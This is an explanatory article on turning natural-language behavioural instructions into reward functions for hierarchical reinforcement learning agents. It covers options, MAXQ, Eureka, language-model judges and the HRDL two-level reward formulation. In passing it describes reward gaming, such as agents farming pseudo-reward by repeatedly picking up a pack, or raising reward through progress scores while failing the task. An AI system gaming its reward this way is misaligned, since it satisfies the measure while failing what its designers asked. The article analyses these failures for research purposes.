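# Turning Natural-Language Instructions About Behaviour into Rewards for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Agents

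## The problem and the parts of a hierarchical agent

Reinforcement learning trains software agents, including robot controllers, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called a reward that rates what it has just done, and gradually changes its behaviour to increase the total. The rule that produces the rewards is the reward function. Writing a good reward function is hard even when the only aim is to finish a task. It is harder when the person setting the task also cares how the agent does it and says so in ordinary language. Reward design from language is the attempt to turn such statements into reward functions automatically, usually with a large language model. The problem takes a particular form for hierarchical agents, which choose subtasks at one level and carry them out at another.

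A simplified version of the Rescue World environment from *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem. A robot on a grid must deliver two food packs and two medical packs. It can move one cell in any of four directions, pick up a pack or drop it. Each delivery earns 30 points and each time step loses 1. A person then instructs the robot to finish delivering one type of pack before starting the other, and to enter the yellow danger zones only when carrying nothing.

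A robot that brings in all four packs by the shortest route has completed the task, whatever order it chose and whatever ground it crossed, but it may not have done the task as asked. Two food packs and two medical packs can arrive in six orders of type. Only two of those orders satisfy the instruction, and the robot earns no extra points for those two. The points are the *task reward*, which the robot receives for completing the task and which stays the same whatever else people ask for. The instruction is a *behavioural specification*, a statement in ordinary language of how a task should be done.

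This specification contains two rules that apply at different scales. The ordering rule applies to the choice of the next pack, which the agent makes once per pack. The danger-zone rule applies to single moves, and only to some of them, since the agent may enter a yellow cell on the way to a pack but not on the way back. Most of the mechanisms described below exist because an agent can make decisions at both scales.

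### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process is the standard model of an agent that makes a sequence of decisions. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each possible next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. In the example, the state consists of the map, the robot's position and whatever it is holding. "Markov" means that the reward and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state.

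A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of taking each action. Training aims at the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the discounted sum of future rewards:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, delaying a delivery by ten steps reduces its 30 points to about 27; with γ = 0.9, it reduces them to about 10. The discount is optional for tasks that are sure to end. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, Dietterich (2008) defines the return of such tasks as the plain total of their rewards. By this definition, a robot that makes its four deliveries in 50 steps has a return of 120 − 50 = 70.

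### Options and the semi-Markov decision process

Single moves are an awkward vocabulary for the ordering rule. "Left", "left", "up" and "pick" do add up to fetching a food pack, but no one of them is the decision to fetch food. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, gave reinforcement learning a unit of the right size, the *option*: a subtask that lasts several steps. An option has three components:

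- a policy of its own, which chooses actions while the option runs;
- a termination condition, which gives the probability that the option ends in each state;
- an initiation set, the states in which the agent may start it.

Their example is an option for opening a door. Its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, its termination condition is met when the door is open, and its initiation set contains only states with a door. The delivery robot needs four options: go to food, deliver food, go to medicine and deliver medicine. Each "go to" option ends when the robot is holding the pack, and each "deliver" option ends when the pack is on the ground at its destination.

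An agent with options runs in a loop. A *high-level policy* picks an option based on the state. The option's own policy, the *low-level policy*, then chooses one action after another, and after every action the termination condition determines whether the option stops or continues. When it stops, the high-level policy picks again. Designers can also add a time limit to end an option that gets stuck. The combined behaviour is no longer Markov at the level of single actions, because each action depends on the current option as well as the state. In the same cell, holding nothing, the robot may go left if it is fetching food and right if it is fetching medicine.

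High-level choices therefore take varying amounts of time, which an ordinary Markov decision process does not represent. A *semi-Markov decision process* is a decision model in which each choice may last a varying number of steps. Sutton and colleagues show that adding any fixed set of options to a Markov decision process produces a semi-Markov one. The reward for choosing an option is the expected discounted sum of everything the agent collects until the option ends. If "deliver food" takes six steps and γ is 1, the option is a single choice worth 30 − 6 = 24 points to the high-level policy. With γ below 1, all rewards after the option would also be multiplied by γ⁶, because six steps have passed.

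### Managers, workers and three kinds of reward

The task reward is poorly suited to training the low-level policy here because it gives nothing for picking up a pack of either type. Feudal reinforcement learning, an older design, handles this by splitting the agent into a manager and a worker. *Discovering Temporal Structure*, an overview of the field by Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), describes a manager that sets subgoals and rewards the worker for reaching them, using a coarser view of the world that omits the worker's details. Qian and colleagues adopt a version in which the manager learns from the task reward and the worker learns from a separate *pseudo-reward* for progress on the current subtask.

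Dietterich's method, *MAXQ*, defines each subtask by a condition for ending and a pseudo-reward, a local reward that scores the states in which the subtask may end. It uses the pseudo-reward only to train the subtask's own policy. As *Hierarchical Linearly-Solvable Markov Decision Problems* (2016) notes, the pseudo-reward does not contribute to the value function, the agent's estimate of how much reward lies ahead. Otherwise the robot in the example, which gets a pseudo-reward for each pick-up, could raise its total reward by picking up and putting down the same pack all day.

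A behavioural specification then needs a reward of its own, the *designed reward*, which someone writes or a program learns in order to make the agent follow the instruction. The delivery robot ends up with three:

| Reward | What it pays for in the example | When the instruction changes |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 30 points per delivery, minus 1 per step | Stays the same |
| Pseudo-reward | Taking hold of a food pack while "go to food" runs; dropping it in the right place while "deliver food" runs | Stays the same |
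| Designed reward | Going back for the second food pack after delivering the first; a charge for each yellow cell entered with a pack in hand | Someone has to produce a new one |

The designed reward in the last row has one part for each level of the agent. Qian and colleagues formally study whether it could instead be a *flat reward*, which depends only on the current state and action.

### What splitting a task buys, and what it costs

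Researchers introduced hierarchy into reinforcement learning to make long tasks learnable, well before anyone wanted to attach instructions to it. Dietterich's basic reason is that information about a reward has to travel backward along the path that led to it, so longer paths make learning slower. Rescue World requires eight subtasks of up to about ten steps each, so choosing by subtask reduces a sequence of up to about eighty moves to eight choices. Klissarov and colleagues list further gains. An agent that commits to a whole subtask explores more purposefully than one that decides at every step. It can trace a bad outcome to a bad subtask before looking for the bad move inside it, and it can reuse learned subtasks in other tasks. People can also follow a sequence of named subtasks far more easily than a stream of motor commands, which matters if they are to give instructions about the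 agent's behaviour.

These gains depend on splitting the task well. The best possible policy can always be written in single actions, but a fixed set of options may rule it out. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a door-opening skill that fails on a door that sticks and needs an unusual push. They also warn that an agent can need more experience to discover its own subtasks than to solve the task without them.

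Even when the options are sensible, each low-level policy may be the best one for its own pseudo-reward while the agent as a whole does worse than it could. Dietterich calls this recursive optimality. Suppose the pseudo-reward for "go to food" is the same for either of two food packs. The robot will then learn to fetch the nearer one, even on maps where fetching the farther one first would shorten the whole trip. The pseudo-reward does not depend on what happens after the subtask, and the high-level policy cannot select the farther pack because no option specifies it.

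The available options also limit which behavioural instructions the high-level policy can follow. If the designer had given the robot only one option, "fetch the nearest pack", the high-level policy could not choose between food and medicine, and no reward at that level could make it follow the ordering rule.

### The reward design problem

So far "a good designed reward" has meant one that gets the agent to behave as asked. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, made this idea exact by separating two functions that people often confuse. The agent learns from the reward function, while the designer scores how things turned out with a *fitness function* that the agent never sees. The designer then searches for the best reward function by letting the agent learn from each candidate across a range of environments, scoring the agent's whole history with the fitness function,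 and keeping the candidate with the highest expected score.

Their experiments show that the best reward can differ from the fitness score handed out in small pieces. In one of them, an agent lives in a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness goes up by one for every step on which the agent is not hungry. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. The experimenters tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a value to the four combinations of hunger and thirst, over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The best one gave the agent −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty. Every reward function that did better than the best one based on fitness alone penalised thirst. The size of the penalty also mattered, because some reward functions made relieving thirst so attractive that the agent drank when it should have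 been eating.

The result depends on the agent having a limited lifetime in which to learn. Rewarding it for something indirectly useful lets it learn early on what it would otherwise learn from the fitness score only after much exploration. Designers can therefore reward whatever helps. But inspecting a reward function is a poor way to judge it, so they have to train an agent on it and see how the agent behaves.

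Qian and colleagues restate the problem in four parts: a world model (a Markov decision process without its reward), a space of candidate reward functions, a training procedure A that turns a reward function r into a policy, and a fitness function F that scores the policy. The goal is to find the reward function r that maximises F(A(r)). Here F scores a trained policy, whereas Singh and colleagues scored the agent's entire history of learning, and the designer can learn about F only by submitting policies and seeing their scores. For the delivery robot, F would be high when all four packs arrive, the types stay together and the robot never carries a pack through a yellow cell. F might be a program that checks these things, or a person who watches a recording and gives a mark. Either way, each evaluation requires a training run, so trying reward functions at random is rarely practical.

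### What a sentence supplies and what it leaves out

An instruction in plain language narrows the search with little effort. Qian and colleagues argue that a designer can write the task reward once and reuse it, but every new behavioural specification requires a new designed reward, so the work grows in proportion to the number of behaviours people want. Few of the people who want these behaviours can write reward code, while almost anyone can say "finish the food first". Language also suits layered instructions, in which one clause gives the order of subtasks and the next describes how to do them. The argument is strongest for wishes that remain stable, because a designed reward works through training and can't help a person who changes their mind halfway through a delivery.

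The sentence is only one of the inputs. Someone must already have defined the options and the pseudo-reward that trains each one. The words must also correspond to something in the state. A reward function can use "danger zone" only once the phrase is matched to the code that marks a yellow cell on the map, so Qian and colleagues give the language model parts of the environment's source code. Some words have no counterpart in the state. The ordering rule depends on which type of pack the robot delivered last, but once it has delivered one of each type, the map looks the same whichever went last.

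The designed reward must also be the right size relative to the task reward. Suppose a short cut through two yellow cells saves the loaded robot four steps, and so 4 points. A designed reward that subtracts 1 point per yellow cell expresses the rule correctly but has no effect, because the short cut still comes out 2 points ahead. At 5 points per cell, the robot goes round. If the penalty is far above the 30 points for a delivery, and some yellow cell is unavoidable, the robot may do best by leaving the packs where they are. Nothing in the instruction indicates which of these numbers to use. Qian and colleagues therefore tell the language model the approximate size of the task reward, though they withhold the code that computes it.

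## Eureka and other systems that write one reward function from a description

The only sure way to test a reward function is to train an agent on it. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) presents a system of the same name that has a language model write many reward functions, trains an agent on each, and uses a score to choose which one the model revises next. The system ends with one flat reward function, written as a program.

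### The search over reward code

Eureka starts from a description of the task, the code of the simulator and a fitness function F. It then works in rounds:

1. A script extracts the part of the simulator's code that computes what the agent observes, without any existing reward. This goes into the prompt with the task description and some general advice on format.
2. The language model writes 16 reward functions independently. Some of them crash, but in every environment that Ma and colleagues tried, at least one of the first 16 ran.
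3. An agent trains on each working candidate, and F scores the policy that results.
4. Eureka keeps the candidate with the highest score and turns its training record into text.
5. The language model reads the winning code and the record, and writes 16 new versions.

After five rounds, the search returns the best reward function it has found. Ma and colleagues ran the whole search five times per task, which took up to 400 training runs.

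Eureka calls the text in step 4 *reward reflection*. A fitness score of 0.2 doesn't show which part of a reward is at fault, so each candidate has to report its components separately, and the text lists the value of every component at intervals during training. Under the rules in the prompt, the model should rescale, rewrite or drop a component that hardly changes, shrink one that is much larger than the others, and start again if the agent almost never succeeds.

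One of their examples concerns a robot hand that has to turn an object to a target angle. With e for the error in angle and d for the distance from the nearest fingertip to the object, the first draft was

r = exp(−20e) + d

The second term is a mistake, since it pays the hand for keeping away from the object. The revised version was

r = 0.5 exp(−30e) + 0.3 exp(−10d) − 0.2p

where p is a new penalty on fast spinning. The revision corrected the distance term and changed the weights. But the formula for p has a fault of its own: it equals 1 just above the speed limit of 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as the object spins faster, so the fastest spins cost almost nothing. No step of the search checks whether a component does what its name suggests. A mistake of this kind survives unless it lowers F.

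### Results on 29 simulated tasks

Ma and colleagues used an early version of GPT-4 and tested Eureka on 29 tasks with ten kinds of simulated robot. Nine tasks came with the IsaacGym simulator, and 20 came from a benchmark of two-handed manipulation. They compared Eureka's rewards with those that each benchmark's researchers had written by hand. Eureka matched or beat the human reward on all nine IsaacGym tasks and 15 of the other 20, or 83% of all tasks, the figure in the paper's abstract. The average improvement was 52%, on a scale where 0 is the result of training directly on F and 1 is the result of the human reward. The average caps each task's score at 3 because a few scores were extreme.

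Eureka had an advantage in this comparison because it used F to select its rewards and F was also used to grade them, while the human rewards had been through no such search. However, the benchmark's settings for the learning algorithm had been tuned to the human rewards, which gave those an advantage too.

Both the search and the feedback improved Eureka's rewards. Two rounds of 16 candidates did better than one round of 32, and removing the component values from the feedback lowered the average score on the IsaacGym tasks by 28.6%. When Ma and colleagues started the search from a human-written reward, the result beat both the human reward and ordinary Eureka on every task they tried. They suggest that people generally know which quantities matter but are worse at combining them, which is consistent with how hard it is to choose penalty sizes by hand.

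Eureka's best-known demonstration is a simulated hand that spins a pen. The researchers fixed a sequence of target poses, and the simulator moved on to the next pose whenever the hand reached the current one. Eureka's reward function therefore only had to reward reaching the current pose and did not encode the sequence.

### When the score and the description differ

Almost all the descriptions in these tests state a goal, such as balancing the pole, opening the cabinet, or running as fast as possible. A few of the manipulation tasks also say how the robot should achieve it. In the kettle task, the robot should hold the kettle in one hand and the bucket in the other, and pour water from the kettle into the bucket. The fitness function counts a success whenever the kettle's spout is within 0.05 of the bucket, so a robot that pushed the kettle against the bucket with both hands would pass.

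The descriptions of two door tasks both ask the robot to close an open door, but one task's fitness function counts a handle distance above 0.5 as success and the other's counts a distance below 0.5. If the distance means the same thing in both tasks, a reward that followed the description would fail one of them. The description influences which programs the language model writes, but the fitness function F determines which are kept.

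This matters little on a benchmark that already has a suitable F for each task, but it matters more for behavioural specifications. Suppose someone wants a Rescue World robot to avoid yellow cells and uses the task reward as F. A robot that carries a pack through two yellow cells might finish with 70 points, and one that goes round them with 66. Eureka would keep the first robot's reward function and discard the one that produced the requested behaviour.

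To avoid this, someone has to write a new F that also checks the two rules in the instruction. That is easier than writing a reward, because F only has to score a finished run and need not guide the learning. But someone still has to match the instruction's words to the simulator in code, which is much of the work people hoped to hand to the language model. A second instruction needs a second F and another search.

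For some goals there may be no practical F. Ma and colleagues give the example of running with a natural gait. In a variant of Eureka for such cases, the language model writes one reward function per round, and a person watches the resulting behaviour and comments on it in everyday words. The researchers trained a simulated humanoid this way and showed 20 students videos of it beside the humanoid from the ordinary search. A large majority preferred the one trained with comments, although it ran somewhat slower and so scored lower on the original F, which measured speed.

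### Templates and comments

Language to Rewards, another system of the same period, uses two prompts. With the first, a language model fills in a template that describes a motion. With the second, it turns that description into calls to reward functions that people wrote beforehand. For the humanoid, the result was three lines that set a torso height of 1.1, a speed of 3.6 and a heading of 0. The template can describe a manner of moving, but only in terms that its designers foresaw.

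Ma and colleagues rebuilt Language to Rewards for their benchmarks. It performed about as well as Eureka on simple tasks but much worse on complex ones, even though its building blocks came largely from the human-written rewards. The three-line reward for the humanoid scored 0.0. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Language to Rewards, which was designed for one robot performing many tasks, with a template made for that robot.

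Text2Reward has a language model write a reward function as free-form code, given a goal and a compact description of the environment. After each round of training, a person must watch the agent and give feedback, which the model uses to revise the code. This feedback can address how the agent behaves as well as whether it reaches the goal. The method doesn't require anyone to write a fitness function.

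### A language model as the judge of style

In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) used a language model's judgments as the reward instead of reward code. At the end of each episode, a program builds a prompt from a description of the task, the user's examples or explanation of what they want, a transcript of what the agent did, and a question asking whether the agent behaved as the user wanted. The language model, a version of GPT-3, answers yes or no, and the agent learns from a reward of 1 for yes and 0 for no.

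Their most demanding test was a negotiation. Two agents, Alice and Bob, divide a set of books, hats and balls over at most 100 steps. Each has private values for the items and can earn up to 10 points, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. Kwon and colleagues trained Alice to negotiate in four styles. The language model never saw the definitions of the styles. It saw three sample negotiations for each, with a yes or no and a short explanation. After training, the four versions of Alice behaved as follows:

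| Style | Definition used to check the result | Alice's points minus Bob's | Share of Alice's statements that were distinct | Negotiations ending in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versatile | Never makes the same proposal twice | 0.17 | 99% | 98% |
| Push-over | Gets fewer points than Bob | −2.95 | 82% | 100% |
| Competitive | Gets more points than Bob | 2.92 | 74% | 88% |
| Stubborn | Keeps making the same proposal | 1.36 | 52% | 82% |

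The final score determines whether Alice counts as a "push-over" or "competitive", while "versatile" and "stubborn" describe how she negotiates. Two negotiations can end in the same division of the items even if her style was completely different, and the judge can tell them apart because it reads the whole transcript.

On average, the language model gave the right verdict 90% of the time, against 50% for a small network trained on the same three examples. Agents trained on the language model's verdicts showed the intended style in 80% of cases, compared with 33% for agents trained on the small network's verdicts and 84% for agents trained on the true definitions. The small network needed hundreds more labelled examples to match the language model's verdicts.

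Accurate verdicts were not always enough to train an agent. For "versatile", the small network was about as accurate as the language model, but only because it answered no 96% of the time and no was usually correct. With so few yes answers, an agent would have almost nothing to learn from. The wording of the examples also affected accuracy. For "stubborn", the language model was 97% accurate, but it averaged 91% when the word was replaced with synonyms and 79% when the explanations were changed or removed.

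Kwon and colleagues also ran a pilot in which ten people each chose their own style, such as "polite" or "ambitious", and picked three sample negotiations to illustrate it. On a scale from 1 to 5, the users rated the resulting agents' fit with their chosen style at 3.72 on average, compared with 1.56 for agents trained on the same examples with the answers reversed. This is good evidence that the examples steered the agent, though an agent trained to do the opposite is a weak baseline.

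No one had to supply a fitness function for training, and the definitions in the table were used only to check the results. But the verdict replaced the task reward. Alice learned to be stubborn without being rewarded for reaching a deal, and 18% of her negotiations ended with nothing for either side. A delivery robot trained on a verdict about order alone would have the same problem. The judge also gives only one yes or no per episode, so the agent has to work out which of its proposals mattered. Every training episode needs another answer from the language model, whereas a reward program, once written, runs without the model.

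### Automatic scores and shorter searches

Later work has tried to remove the hand-written score. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, call the dependence on it Eureka's key limitation. Their system, LEARN-Opt, takes a written description of the machine and the objective. Language models write the candidate rewards and the metrics for ranking them, and the system applies these metrics to recorded states and actions. Cardenoso and Caarls report results comparable to Eureka's or better, but they found that the average candidate fails, so the method needs several runs to find a good one.

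This comes closest to what a new behavioural specification requires, since metrics would be derived from each new sentence. Its weakness is that the reward and the metric come from the same description. If the model misreads "danger zone" the same way both times, the faulty reward will still score well on the metric.

Other researchers have kept the benchmark's score and tried to search less wastefully. Mo (2026), in *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning*, treats a reward as a sum of separate terms. The language model writes several versions of each term, and the system measures how similar they are, both as text and in meaning. The uncertainty of a term is

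U = 1 − max(text similarity, semantic similarity)

The system rewrites terms with a high U first. A standard optimisation method then tunes the numbers in each term separately before the system adds the terms together. Similarity is only a rough guide, because several versions can share the same error.

On the IsaacGym tasks, Mo reports an average score of 5.62, against 2.66 for Eureka and 2.78 for Text2Reward. On the two-handed tasks, Mo's method succeeds 65.6% of the time, against 55.3% for Eureka and 56.9% for Text2Reward. These are large gains, but they come from a single-author preprint. The IsaacGym average would also be impossible under the cap of 3 that Ma and colleagues used, so a few tasks with extreme scores may account for much of it.

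The behavioural specification in Mo's worked example requires a four-legged robot to walk at 1 metre per second in a straight line, without falling or making needless jerks and turns. The reward has terms for speed, stability and smoothness, and each term needs its own objective before it can be tuned. The published tests use only the benchmarks' task scores, so they don't show whether the robots moved more smoothly.

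Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, avoid the search. In a single exchange, GPT-4o divides the task into subtasks, writes a function that works out from the state which subtask is current, and writes a progress function Φ that scores how far along the whole task is. The agent's reward at each step is

r = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) + a bonus on success

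On two of the hardest simulated robot-arm tasks, their method succeeded nearly always, while the methods they compared it with, including Text2Reward, succeeded less than 15% of the time. When they gave the agent Φ itself as its reward at every step, its total reward kept rising while its success rate fell, because it could earn reward for being far along in the task without finishing it.

The first two terms are a form of potential-based shaping, which adds reward equal to the discounted change in a score assigned to each state. Such terms speed up learning without changing which policies are best, so Φ cannot compromise the task, but it also cannot enforce a particular way of doing it. A progress function that rises faster when the food comes first may help the delivery robot learn, but delivering the medicine first remains just as good if it was under the original reward.

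The systems differ in what people described and in what decided whether a reward was good enough:

| System | What the language described | What selected or corrected the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | Mostly goals | A fitness function from the benchmark |
| Eureka with human comments | A goal, then a manner of running | A person's comments |
| Language to Rewards | A motion, within a fixed template | No score; people wrote the template and reward terms |
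| Text2Reward | A goal, then comments on the result | A person's comments |
| Kwon and colleagues | Goals and negotiating styles | No selection; the language model's verdict is the reward |
| LEARN-Opt | A goal | Metrics written by a language model |
| Chain of Uncertain Rewards | Goals in the tests, manner in the worked example | Benchmark scores |
| Progress Reward Model | A goal | No selection; the simulator's success signal supplies the bonus |

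Apart from the judge in the negotiation, all of these systems produce flat rewards. The Progress Reward Model does too, even though it uses subtasks, because a function of the state identifies the current subtask and no high-level policy chooses it. Such a function has no record of which pack the delivery robot brought in last. Qian and colleagues prove that some instructions cannot be expressed by any flat reward, however good the search.

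## A two-level reward: the HRDL formulation and what it can express

A flat reward function takes the current state and action as inputs. Qian and colleagues replace it with two functions, one for each level of the agent, that each take an option as an additional input. They call the task of finding a good pair Hierarchical Reward Design (HRD), and the version that starts from a natural-language instruction Hierarchical Reward Design from Language (HRDL).

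### The two reward functions

The *low-level reward*, r_L(s, o, a), scores action a in state s while option o is running, so rules about how to carry out a subtask belong here. The *high-level reward*, r_H(o⁻, s, o), scores the choice of option o in state s when the previous option was o⁻. Its value covers the option's whole run, and it is where rules about which subtask comes next belong.

An HRD problem has the four parts of the ordinary reward design problem (world model, candidate rewards, training procedure A and fitness function F) plus a finite set of options. Each candidate is a pair of rewards (r_H, r_L). Procedure A uses the pair to train a high-level and a low-level policy, and F scores the two policies together. The goal is to find the pair that maximises F(A(r_H, r_L)).

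HRDL adds three inputs: the task reward, the pseudo-reward r_p and the behavioural specification, which is a string of text. It also restricts F to evaluating finished agents. This rules out a search like Eureka's, which uses F to decide which reward to revise. During training, the specification is the only guide to how the person wants the task done, and a misreading can go unnoticed until someone evaluates the agent.

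The output is a pair of designed rewards, written here as d_H and d_L. The agent trains on each of them together with a reward that already exists:

r_L(s, o, a) = r_p(s, o, a) + d_L(s, o, a)

r_H(o⁻, s, o) = r_opt(s, o) + d_H(o⁻, s, o)

The term r_opt is the task reward that the agent can expect to collect while option o runs.

Suppose the delivery robot has brought in one food pack and still has another food pack and two medical packs to fetch. Going for medicine next would make the whole trip three steps shorter, so the task reward is 3 points higher for medicine. If d_H adds 5 points for choosing "go to food" straight after "deliver food", the total reward is 2 points higher for food. While the robot carries the pack back under "deliver food", d_L can subtract 5 points for each yellow cell it enters.

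### Why ordinary learning algorithms still apply

Standard algorithms need a reward that depends only on the current state and action. The low-level reward r_L also depends on the option o, but o stays constant while an option runs. With o fixed at "deliver food", r_L is a function of s and a alone, and the transition dynamics are unchanged. Each option therefore has its own ordinary Markov decision process that lasts until the option's termination condition is met.

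At the high level, the reward also depends on the previous option o⁻, so Qian and colleagues treat the pair (o⁻, s) as the state and the options as the actions. To show that this is a semi-Markov decision process, they need the probability that an option started in s will end in s′ after k steps. They sum over all paths of length k from s to s′, multiplying the probability that the low-level policy and the environment produce each path by the probability that the option stops at s′ and no earlier. This calculation doesn't depend on anything that happened before the current pair. The first option has no predecessor, so they add a dummy option that takes no time.

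The calculation assumes fixed low-level policies, since the probability of each path depends on them. If both levels learned at once, the consequences of choosing an option would keep changing. Qian and colleagues avoid this by training the low level first.

They also describe a version in which the high level makes a choice at every time step, which gives an ordinary Markov decision process. In this version, when an option continues for another step, it counts as the previous option. The agent therefore receives a bonus for "go to food" after "deliver food" only once, on the first step of the trip.

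### Histories that meet in one state

A designer can reproduce any flat reward by using it as d_L and setting d_H to its expected total over each option, so the pair is at least as expressive as a flat reward. Qian and colleagues give two arguments that the pair is strictly more expressive.

The argument about order starts with two different subtasks that leave the agent in the same state. The person wants one follow-up after the first subtask and a different one after the second. A flat reward gives the same total for any given continuation from that state, whatever came before, so it can't favour the right follow-up in both cases. The high-level reward can, because it also depends on o⁻, which differs between the two cases.

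The delivery robot example needs a small change to illustrate this, because the map in Rescue World shows which packs remain. If the robot always starts with two packs of each type, it can infer all the history it needs from the remaining packs. For example, if one food pack and two medical packs remain, the robot began with food and should finish the food. A flat reward can therefore enforce the ordering rule by penalising the robot for picking up medicine in that state and for picking up food in the opposite one.

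Now let the load vary. On Monday there are two food packs and two medical packs, and the robot delivers a food pack. On Tuesday there are one food pack and three medical packs, and it delivers a medical pack. On both days it is now at the drop-off point with one food pack and two medical packs left, and they may even lie in the same cells. It should fetch food on Monday and medicine on Tuesday. No flat reward can favour both choices, but two inequalities are enough for the high-level reward:

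d_H(deliver food, s, go to food) > d_H(deliver food, s, go to medicine)

d_H(deliver medicine, s, go to medicine) > d_H(deliver medicine, s, go to food)

A flat reward can still produce obedience if it is stricter than the instruction. If the reward favours food whenever any food is left, the robot delivers all the food before any medicine every day. This follows the instruction, but the robot can no longer start with medicine when that would be quicker, which the instruction allows. Qian and colleagues count the ordering rule among those that flat rewards cannot represent. That is right if the reward has to allow both orders, as the instruction does, but too strong if the robot only has to obey.

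The stricter reward can also fail when the robot doesn't control its starting point. Suppose Tuesday's food pack arrives late, after the robot has delivered some medicine. The food-first reward then makes it switch to food while medical packs remain, which breaks the rule.

### Moves that depend on the current subtask

If a rule about execution depends on which option is running, the same action in the same state may be acceptable under one option and unacceptable under another. A flat reward assigns the same number to both cases, so it cannot express the rule.

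The danger-zone rule doesn't illustrate this, because the state already includes what the robot is holding, so a flat reward can penalise entering a yellow cell while carrying a pack. Qian and colleagues acknowledge this and have a better example in iTHOR, a simulated household in which their agent carries apples and eggs from a table to a sink. The agent must stay at least 1.5 metres from a stool on its way to pick up or put down an egg, but not an apple. The state shows when the agent is holding an egg, but on the way to the table its hands are empty, so a step towards the stool looks the same whether it is going for an egg or an apple. The low-level reward can penalise that step under "pick egg" but not under "pick apple".

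Here too, a flat reward can satisfy the instruction by restricting the agent more than necessary. The one Qian and colleagues wrote by hand for this task made the agent avoid the stool on every trip, so it took unnecessary detours on trips for apples.

The delivery robot could similarly be told to avoid yellow cells when going to fetch food, but not when going to fetch medicine. It might then lose 5 points for stepping left onto a yellow cell under "go to food" and none for the same step under "go to medicine", even though it starts in the same cell with empty hands both times.

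### The same rules with a larger state

Both arguments compare functions with different inputs. If a designer adds the previous and current options to the state, a single reward r((s, o⁻, o), a) can express the same rules. Qian and colleagues already add the previous option when they make (o⁻, s) the state of the high-level process. Dietterich had earlier observed that the stack of subtasks in progress can be added to the state.

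The same remedy works for other kinds of memory. A reward machine is a finite automaton that changes state on events and gives rewards based on its state. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes it as a way to keep just enough memory to make a history-dependent reward Markov again. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) notes that adding the state of a suitable machine to the agent's observations makes the environment Markov. The extra expressiveness of HRD therefore comes from the inputs, not from splitting the reward into two functions.

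A fair reply is that choosing the inputs is most of the work. Anyone who adds memory to a state has to decide what to record, write code to update it, and explain it to whoever writes the reward. HRD uses the same two inputs for every task, and a hierarchical agent already has both. The delivery robot has four options and a dummy, so each state has at most 5 × 4 = 20 versions.

A reward that depended on everything the robot had done would be far harder to learn from, because the number of possible histories grows very quickly with their length. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives this as one reason to concentrate on Markov rewards. Option names are also close to the words people use. "Deliver food" appears almost verbatim in an instruction, while a flat reward may have to reconstruct the same fact from coordinates. Experiments are needed to show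 whether this similarity helps a language model write correct rewards.

Because the two functions are separate, a designer can change only the ordering rule by replacing d_H and retraining the high-level policy, while the policies for fetching and delivering stay as they are.

### What one remembered option leaves out

Suppose the robot has three packs of each type and the person says "never deliver three food packs in a row". After three deliveries, its history might be (medicine, food, food) or (food, medicine, food). In both cases one food pack and two medical packs remain, the robot is at the drop-off point, and the previous option was "deliver food". Another food delivery would break the rule only in the first case. The high-level reward assigns a single value to d_H(deliver food, s, go to food), so it cannot distinguish the two cases. The argument against flat rewards is the same, except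 that it concerns the previous subtask rather than the one before it.

The designer can solve the problem by adding a counter for consecutive food deliveries to the state. The counter needs only the values 0, 1 and 2. An automaton can track longer histories of the same kind.

What the reward can express by remembering one option also depends on how the designer divides the task into options. The original ordering rule works because "deliver food" comes immediately before the choice of the next pack. If the designer adds a "recharge" option and the robot uses it between deliveries, the previous option is "recharge", and the reward can express the same instruction only if the state records the type of the last pack.

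### Penalties that do not reach the high level

Another limitation of the composite rewards is that the high-level reward contains the task reward collected during an option and the designed reward d_H, but not d_L. Low-level penalties incurred while carrying out an option therefore have no effect on whether the high-level policy chooses it. For their flat baseline, by contrast, Qian and colleagues include the designed reward at both levels. The agent receives it at each step at the low level, and the high-level reward includes its expected total over each option.

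Suppose the robot is holding a food pack and can deliver it to either of two depots, with a separate option for each. The near depot is four steps away, but every route to it crosses two yellow cells. The far depot is eight steps away over clear ground. The task reward is the same as before, and the designed reward takes off 5 points per yellow cell. If d_H doesn't favour either depot and the rest of the trip is the same, the high-level rewards are:

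| Option | Task reward | Yellow-cell penalty | High-level reward under HRDL | High-level reward with a flat designed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver to near depot | 30 − 4 = 26 | −10 | 26 | 16 |
| Deliver to far depot | 30 − 8 = 22 | 0 | 22 | 22 |

Under HRDL, the high-level policy chooses the near depot, which the low-level policy can't reach without breaking the rule. The flat reward is less expressive but produces better behaviour here. Its penalties count at both levels, so the robot goes to the far depot.

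The HRD definition lets d_H be any function of its inputs, so a designer could remedy this by subtracting 10 points for choosing the near depot in this state. They would then have to predict which route the trained low-level policy will take. It would be easier to run the policy, add up d_L over each option, and include the total in the high-level reward, but the HRDL equations have no such term. The term isn't needed in tasks where the low-level policy can always complete its option without a penalty.

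In Dietterich's MAXQ, penalties at the lower level also count at the upper one. When a parent task calls a child task, the parent's reward for that choice is the total original reward the child can expect to collect. Only the pseudo-reward stays local to the child. HRDL keeps d_L local too, even though d_L represents something the person asked for.

MAXQ is designed to achieve only recursive optimality, where each subtask's policy is the best one given the policies of the subtasks below it. Dietterich contrasts this with a *hierarchically optimal* policy, which collects the most reward of any policy the hierarchy allows.

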